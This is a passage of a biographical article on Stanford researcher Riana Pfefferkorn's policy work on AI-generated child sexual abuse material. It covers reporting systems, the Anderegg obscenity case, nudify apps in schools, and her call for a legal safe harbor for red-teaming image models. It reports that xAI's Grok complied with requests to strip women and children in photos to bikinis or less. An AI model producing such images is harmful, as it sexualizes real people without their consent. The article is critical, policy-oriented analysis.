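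Pfefferkorn considered a safe harbor that would shield platforms from liability for not reporting an image if they believed in good faith that it was wholly virtual. This would reduce the number of reports, but she doubted that Congress would loosen any child-safety duty. She preferred more money for NCMEC and public research into telling real images from fake, with the results available to both defense lawyers and the police. She also proposed a narrow ban on trafficking in models that a person knows were trained on abuse images.

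Two months later, she and eight co-authors, most of them from the Observatory, published a study of the reporting system, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed 66 people at platforms, at NCMEC and in law enforcement, according to Newser's *AI Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*. They found that the CyberTipline leads to rescues and arrests and is "enormously valuable," but that police cannot accurately tell which reports to investigate first. Some reports are false alarms, and others concern memes that many people have shared, often without any sexual interest in children. They recommended better technology at NCMEC and a fairly easy change for platforms, which was to label the memes differently from files that deserve a closer look.

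The interviews support Pfefferkorn's account of an overloaded system, but they also show that volume is only part of the problem, because even a smaller number of badly labeled reports would be hard to rank. The total number of reports has fallen. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* gives a total of 20.5 million for 2024, though that figure does not separate AI-generated files from the rest.

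### The case for a complete ban

The simplest response would be to make every AI-generated image of child abuse illegal. In 2002, Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *Ashcroft* but wrote that the government might have a compelling reason to restrict virtual images if technology ever made it impossible to prove that real ones were real.

Pfefferkorn replied that this had not happened. Defendants had claimed for two decades that their images were computer-generated, and they had nearly always lost because they pointed out that the technology existed but offered no evidence about their own images. Prosecutors must prove that the child in an image is real, but they don't have to disprove mere speculation that the image is computer-generated. She had made the same argument about deepfakes in court, saying there should be a concrete reason for doubt before anyone had to pay for an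 expert.

She also objected in principle that a new ban meant to make up for acquittals based on reasonable doubt assumes the defendants were guilty after all. In her words, the proposal is that if the government cannot prove speech unlawful, "the answer is to make the lawful speech unlawful too." In any case, many people caught with AI images also have photographs of real abuse, and prosecutors can charge them for those.

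The argument from experience is weaker than the argument from principle, because nearly all of those failed defenses date from years when convincing fakes were rare or expensive. Neither argument fully resolves the problem for police, who may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, whatever a jury later decides. Pfefferkorn accepted that this would happen and proposed to address it with the funding and detection research she had asked Congress for. She also noted, without enthusiasm, that the current Supreme Court might overrule *Ashcroft*.

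### The prediction and *United States v. Anderegg*

Pfefferkorn expected prosecutors to avoid the untested "indistinguishable from" language and "rediscover" the child-obscenity statute, Section 1466A, under which they need not prove that a child is real. This would be a marked change, since in December 2023 she found 7,475 federal decisions citing the child pornography statute and only 138 citing Section 1466A. But the *Miller* obscenity test relies on community standards, and juries in the 1990s were still finding gay material obscene when they might have accepted its heterosexual equivalent. She feared that in a close case a defendant's liberty could depend on jurors' feelings about gay or transgender people.

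A test came in May 2024, when federal prosecutors in Wisconsin announced the indictment of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, for allegedly using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of young children and sending some to a minor. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said in the Justice Department's announcement, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM." But the department brought obscenity charges, using Section 1466A for producing, distributing and possessing the images, and did not use the child pornography statute.

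This prosecution closely matches Pfefferkorn's forecast, including the age of the children depicted, though one case does not establish a trend. She had thought prosecutors would choose images of younger children because those would be the easiest to prove obscene. The case began when Meta reported an image to the CyberTipline despite noting that it looked computer-generated. It fits less well with Thiel's prediction on the Lawfare Podcast that cases involving only generated images would be rare.

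Anderegg asked the court to dismiss the possession charge under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects a person's right to keep obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court had refused to extend that right to real CSAM, to protect the children depicted in it. Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge in February 2025 but not the other charges, and prosecutors appealed, as The Independent reported.

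Pfefferkorn had anticipated this difficulty. She noted in her paper that *Stanley* does not cover obscene material that has crossed state lines, such as a download, and that courts usually upheld possession charges for that reason. She called obscene, wholly virtual images made at home on equipment bought through interstate commerce the "closest question." The government relied on that connection to interstate commerce, planning to show that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software.

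The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument on August 25, 2026, in *United States v. Steven Anderegg*. Judge Lee wrote for a unanimous panel that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished what a man kept in his own house. The government conceded that no real child appeared in the images or could be linked to them, so *Osborne* did not apply. The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's remaining arguments in *Ashcroft*, which concerned grooming, the normalizing of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of telling real from fake, and the government had brought no stronger evidence of a link to actual abuse.

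The decision leaves the production, distribution and transfer charges in place, but it removes much of the advantage that Pfefferkorn saw in obscenity law. If someone in the Seventh Circuit only keeps an image at home, prosecutors must again show a connection to a real child, a requirement that Section 1466A was meant to remove.

Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They raised a point the government had not, that training on real CSAM might create demand for it, and cited the discovery of abuse images in a major training dataset. This was close to the theory in Pfefferkorn's paper, but the record was too limited for them to decide it. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The child-protection group PACT, in *Federal Appeals Court Holds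 that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, wants the justices to revisit *Ashcroft* itself, as a decision from the "dial-up era." PACT argues that a model's output depends on the images it learned from even when no particular child is recognizable. If this argument covers only output that depends on actual abuse images, the Court could accept it without overruling *Ashcroft*, but prosecutors would then have to prove what was in the training data.

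### The end of the Observatory

The Observatory was in decline by the time Anderegg was indicted. Republicans in Congress, led by Representative Jim Jordan, had accused its researchers of helping the government censor conservatives through their work on election and vaccine rumors. The researchers denied it. They and the university faced subpoenas and lawsuits, which were expensive to answer. Stamos had stepped down as director in late 2023, and Stanford did not renew the contract of Renée DiResta, the research manager. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the university was dismantling the group.

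Stanford disputed that description. It said the Observatory's founding grants were running out, that outside pressure had not shut it down, and that its child-safety work would continue under new leadership. The university also said the lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research. Jordan celebrated the news as a victory for free speech, while critics of the university thought it had given in to a political campaign. The funding problem and the political pressure are compatible explanations, since a research group under subpoena costs more to run and is harder to raise money for.

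In July, Pfefferkorn announced her move to HAI in a second post titled *New Role at Stanford*. She described the previous couple of months as "tumultuous, for the nation, for my workplace, and for me personally," and gave no reason for leaving. She said the new job would give her more time to study AI's effects on society. At the end of that month, Pfefferkorn (2024) wrote in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the system for reporting child exploitation had already improved in several ways since the Observatory's April study.

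## Policy fellow at Stanford HAI, since 2024

When Pfefferkorn announced her move to HAI in July 2024, she noted that some of her most influential work since 2018 had concerned AI. She hoped to propose remedies for harms that were already affecting real people, and said she would keep defending encryption. That September she told Stanford HAI that she planned to study what happens to private messages when AI runs on a person's device. Even with end-to-end encryption, software on the phone can read a message before it leaves or after it arrives. She also wanted to find ways to resist the use of AI for surveillance.

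In the same interview she said that before writing a bill about a new technology, lawmakers should ask whether an existing law will do. If they need a new one, they should draft it in general but clear language so that it also covers technologies not yet invented. She had already reasoned this way about deepfakes in court, where she thought the old rules were enough. At HAI she turned to AI-generated CSAM and decided that existing law was the obstacle on one question, the testing of AI models.

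### The 2025 study of AI-generated CSAM

At the end of May 2025, Pfefferkorn and Stanford colleagues, including Shelby Grossman, published a long report on how schools, platforms, police, legislators and victims were dealing with AI-generated CSAM. They interviewed 52 people, most of them in the United States, between June 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included nine employees of nongovernmental organizations, eight staff at platforms and AI companies, eight providers of online training for schools, six current or former law enforcement officers and three NCMEC employees. Two were victims of nudify apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The researchers also coded state legislation and obtained documents from four public school districts.

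Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that platforms were reporting the CSAM they discovered but not systematically trying to determine whether it was AI-generated. One platform employee told the researchers that companies report everything "for fear of missing something." The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, but NCMEC employees confirmed that they receive AI-generated files without it ticked. NCMEC and the police therefore have to identify the AI-generated material themselves, as Pfefferkorn had predicted in her Lawfare paper.

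Frontline platform staff believed there was still little AI-generated CSAM on their services. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. The staff's impression is hard to compare with that total because the interviews ended in February 2025 and the total depends on how platforms label their reports.

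The researchers urged platforms to label AI-generated material accurately and to tell NCMEC how they decide what is AI-generated. But Pfefferkorn criticized the STOP CSAM Act, a Senate bill that would make labeling compulsory. Platforms would have to indicate whether anyone had used software to create or alter an image, if that information was "reasonably available." A platform that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000.

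In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), she argued that the wording covered far more than generative AI. A platform would tick the same box for a picture of an imaginary child and for a photograph of a child currently being abused that someone had merely converted to grayscale, so police could not use the box to decide which case was urgent. Moderators would also have to spend longer looking at images that one platform employee described as "out of nightmares." If a platform mistook a real child for a generated one, investigators might put the case aside.

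The penalties cover only knowing violations, so an honest mistake should not lead to a fine. Pfefferkorn answered that even a platform that was eventually cleared could face an expensive and intrusive investigation. She conceded that a mandate might make reports more consistent. Congress could address her complaint about the wording by limiting the duty to generative AI, but that would not help the moderators.

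Models can also label images as they generate them. Pfefferkorn and Caroline Meinhardt, another HAI researcher, studied such labels for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media. "Direct disclosure" is a label that viewers can see, while "indirect disclosure" is a signal embedded in the file. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, they point out that offenders have little reason to disclose anything, and that creating CSAM does harm even if nobody shares it. They still want developers to build in both kinds of disclosure, because moderators, researchers and police can use them.

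### Nudify apps in schools

On July 21, 2025, HAI published a brief that Pfefferkorn wrote alone, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. It draws on the same interviews as the May report but deals mainly with schools and what state lawmakers should do about them.

Nudify apps take no skill to use, and many do not reliably block photographs of minors. Starting in mid-2023, boys at several American schools used them to make fake nudes of female classmates. The interviewees disagreed about how common this was, and some had not heard that it was a problem. Pfefferkorn concluded that the number of incidents did not seem overwhelming and that schools still had time to prepare.

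Her sample was weak on this point because the researchers interviewed only one teacher and could not get interviews with school leaders. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 17 American teenagers reported being a victim of deepfake nudes. If that is right, the adults she interviewed never hear about many cases. Pfefferkorn suggested that schools might be handling incidents quietly.

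She found that most schools were not warning students about the apps, though she acknowledged that a warning might prompt some students to try them. Teachers generally had no training in what to do after an incident. Some schools acted slowly on tips, failed to tell the authorities, or focused on discipline at the expense of the victims. Victims said they had missed classes and given up activities, and they feared that the pictures would turn up when they applied to college or for a job.

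Pfefferkorn first recommends that states specify in their mandatory reporting statutes whether school staff must report deepfake nudes that students make of their classmates. Most states require staff to report suspected sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce CSAM. But a girl whose classmate alters her photograph took no part in producing the image, so staff may not know whether the duty applies. Following her rule of turning to existing law first, Pfefferkorn also suggests defining deepfake nudes as bullying. Almost every state already requires schools to have a bullying policy, so this change would oblige schools to plan for such incidents.

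She argued that states should not punish children who make these images like adults. Dozens of states had passed laws on AI-generated CSAM, but few of the laws provided for offenders who were children, and some of the legislators and aides interviewed admitted that they had not really considered them. Some interviewees doubted that criminal charges suited people whose brains were still developing, while others rejected the idea that these were just "kids making bad decisions." Pfefferkorn shared the doubts, adding that the United States already locks up young people at a higher rate than other countries. She preferred the approach of a few states that require counseling or education for young or first-time offenders. A survey she cites found that most minors know it is illegal to make such images, which weakens any excuse based on ignorance but not the argument about immaturity.

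### The case for a testing safe harbor

Counseling and reporting deal with images that already exist. To prevent new ones, Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to do more red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the fault.

Testing whether a model can produce CSAM may be a crime if the test succeeds. Pfefferkorn explained to Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that a tester who prompts a model for such an image is technically requesting its production, and then possesses the result. Federal law has no exception for research. In the 2025 interviews, employees said they did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and companies feared both prosecution and bad publicity. Offenders have no such inhibitions, so they may find weaknesses that the developers never looked for. Pfefferkorn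 therefore asks Congress for a safe harbor to protect responsible testers who meet set conditions.

The First Amendment limits she described in 2024 are of little use to a tester, who cannot know in advance whether an image will be obscene or resemble a real child. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Anderegg* would not help much either, because it protects private possession at home.

AI companies have an obvious interest in blaming the law for inadequate testing, but Thorn, a child-protection organization, has the same complaint. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith says the organization would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Kale and colleagues write that developers either test for harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject. They add that US law enforcement can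 legally assess a model's ability to produce CSAM but may lack the money or expertise, while NCMEC has the expertise in CSAM but may not test models directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's own experts nonetheless do red teaming for child sexual exploitation, but did not explain how they handle the legal risk.

Removing abuse images from training data is an alternative to testing, but it may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in early experiments with an innocuous subject, her team's model could still produce images of it after they filtered out about 94 percent of the relevant training images.

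Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but the exception protects testers only from state charges. A state legislature cannot grant immunity from federal law, which is stricter, so a company in Arkansas still faces the main risk, federal prosecution.

### The precedent from computer security

Pfefferkorn's favorite precedent comes from computer security. Researchers who looked for flaws in other people's systems once risked charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and the risk discouraged them from reporting what they found. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging "good-faith security research." According to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026), Pfefferkorn stressed that the government acted only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and she warned against another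 such delay.

The comparison works well for incentives, since in both fields legal risk deterred people who were trying to help. It fits the conduct less closely, because a security researcher can find a flaw without creating anything illegal, while a successful CSAM test may leave the tester with an image that is illegal to keep. A safe harbor would need rules on storing, reporting and destroying the results.

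The Justice Department could publish a similar policy on testing as a "comfort letter," and the president could issue an executive order. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that either would help but that a later administration could withdraw it. A company could also negotiate its own agreement with the department, but this would not work for a whole industry. She therefore prefers a short statute.

Someone might pose as a tester to make CSAM. Pfefferkorn suggested limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make impostors easier to exclude but would also leave out independent researchers, whom the 2022 policy protects. Kale and colleagues recommend secure evaluation by vetted institutions, which could include outsiders, but someone would have to vet the institutions.

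She also said that some people in Congress are a political obstacle because they see any protection for testers as a favor to Big Tech, which they would rather punish. Her model for overcoming this was the REPORT Act of 2024, a narrow law that made platforms keep the material in their CyberTipline reports for a year. Her Stanford group's research had shown that the earlier, shorter period hampered investigations, and the Senate passed the law by unanimous consent.

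### Grok and companies that do not want to act

The proposal reached a much larger audience because of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video. Users of his social network X were soon asking it to strip women and children in photographs down to bikinis or less, and it often did. Reuters journalists counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis in one ten-minute period.

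Pfefferkorn responded in the *New York Times* on January 12 with *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), which called for immediate congressional hearings and a safe harbor for testing. Four days later she told PBS, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that she was "not sure that it's as easy as the headline suggests."

Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change, but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer, since the company sells it as "unfiltered." The episode supports that doubt. Many of the requests were for edits to pictures of adults, and CSAM law does not stop a company from testing how its model handles those. xAI also didn't need a test to learn what users were doing in public on X. Pfefferkorn contrasted the company's slow response with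 how swiftly it had intervened the previous summer, when Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler." X announced that week that it would block some edits in places where they were illegal, but the separate Grok Imagine app went on producing explicit images.

A safe harbor would allow companies to test but would not require it. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that xAI looked like an outlier among large platforms, most of which were more cautious, and her proposal suits those companies better. An unwilling company needs a reason to fear the law, and she was not hopeful about enforcement either. Federal prosecutors can charge platforms despite Section 230, but they had not visibly used the CSAM laws to do so. The Trump administration had also moved many child-exploitation investigators to immigration work.

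She had more hope for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's report. But she feared that people would use it to suppress lawful material, and noted that President Trump had said he would use it against unfavorable content about himself. She asked platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive and how many they grant.

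### Testing exemptions by late 2026

Britain has gone further than the United States. In November 2025, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies either could not legally test models for CSAM or faced significant risk if they did. He proposed a legal defense for testers authorized by the government, which would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers could authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

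The resulting Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. It also makes possessing or supplying an AI model optimized to produce CSAM a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. The testing defense can cover that offense too, but it does not apply automatically. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a power for the Secretary of State to permit testing, so companies remain at risk until ministers make regulations and approve them as testers. In July 2026, the law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act* that parts of the Act were not yet in force and that some still depended on further regulations.

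This system deals with Pfefferkorn's worry about impostors by having the government choose the testers. It gives ministers more discretion than the safe harbor she described, and small developers may find authorization harder to get.

In 2026, Kale and colleagues still described intentionally generating CSAM for testing as illegal in the United States. Congress has considered bills to protect other activities. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate sent to the House in May 2026, would shield approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Senator John Cornyn's PROACTIV AI Data Act, introduced in July 2025, would give developers some protection from civil suits if they followed a federal framework for finding and removing CSAM in training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). Neither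 bill would protect a person who prompts a finished model to see what it produces.

### Courts, teaching and current posts

Pfefferkorn has also returned to AI in the courts. By late 2025, judges had begun to raise fines because lawyers were filing so many briefs that cited cases invented by AI. That December, she told Bloomberg Law she hoped the penalties would "make the firm sit up and pay better attention." These fakes are easier to deal with than the deepfakes discussed in her 2020 article, since a judge can look up a citation. In November 2025, commenting in *Nature* on a viral deepfake, she repeated her fear that the people with the fewest resources would suffer most from AI.

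She has trained state-court judges and congressional staff on AI, according to Stanford HAI. Besides her *New York Times* essay, she has written for magazines such as the *Boston Review* and *Scientific American*, and for policy outlets including Just Security, Lawfare, Tech Policy Press and Brookings. She has kept her promise to continue working on encryption, at least as a commentator. In 2025 she explained to NBC News which risks the encrypted app Signal cannot protect against, and discussed with CNN how outsiders might gain access to private messages.

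Pfefferkorn remains a policy fellow at HAI and an affiliate of the Center for Internet and Society. For 2026–2027 she and her HAI colleague Jennifer King are also non-resident fellows at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organization in Washington. The University of Colorado lists her as an advisory board member of its visual evidence lab.
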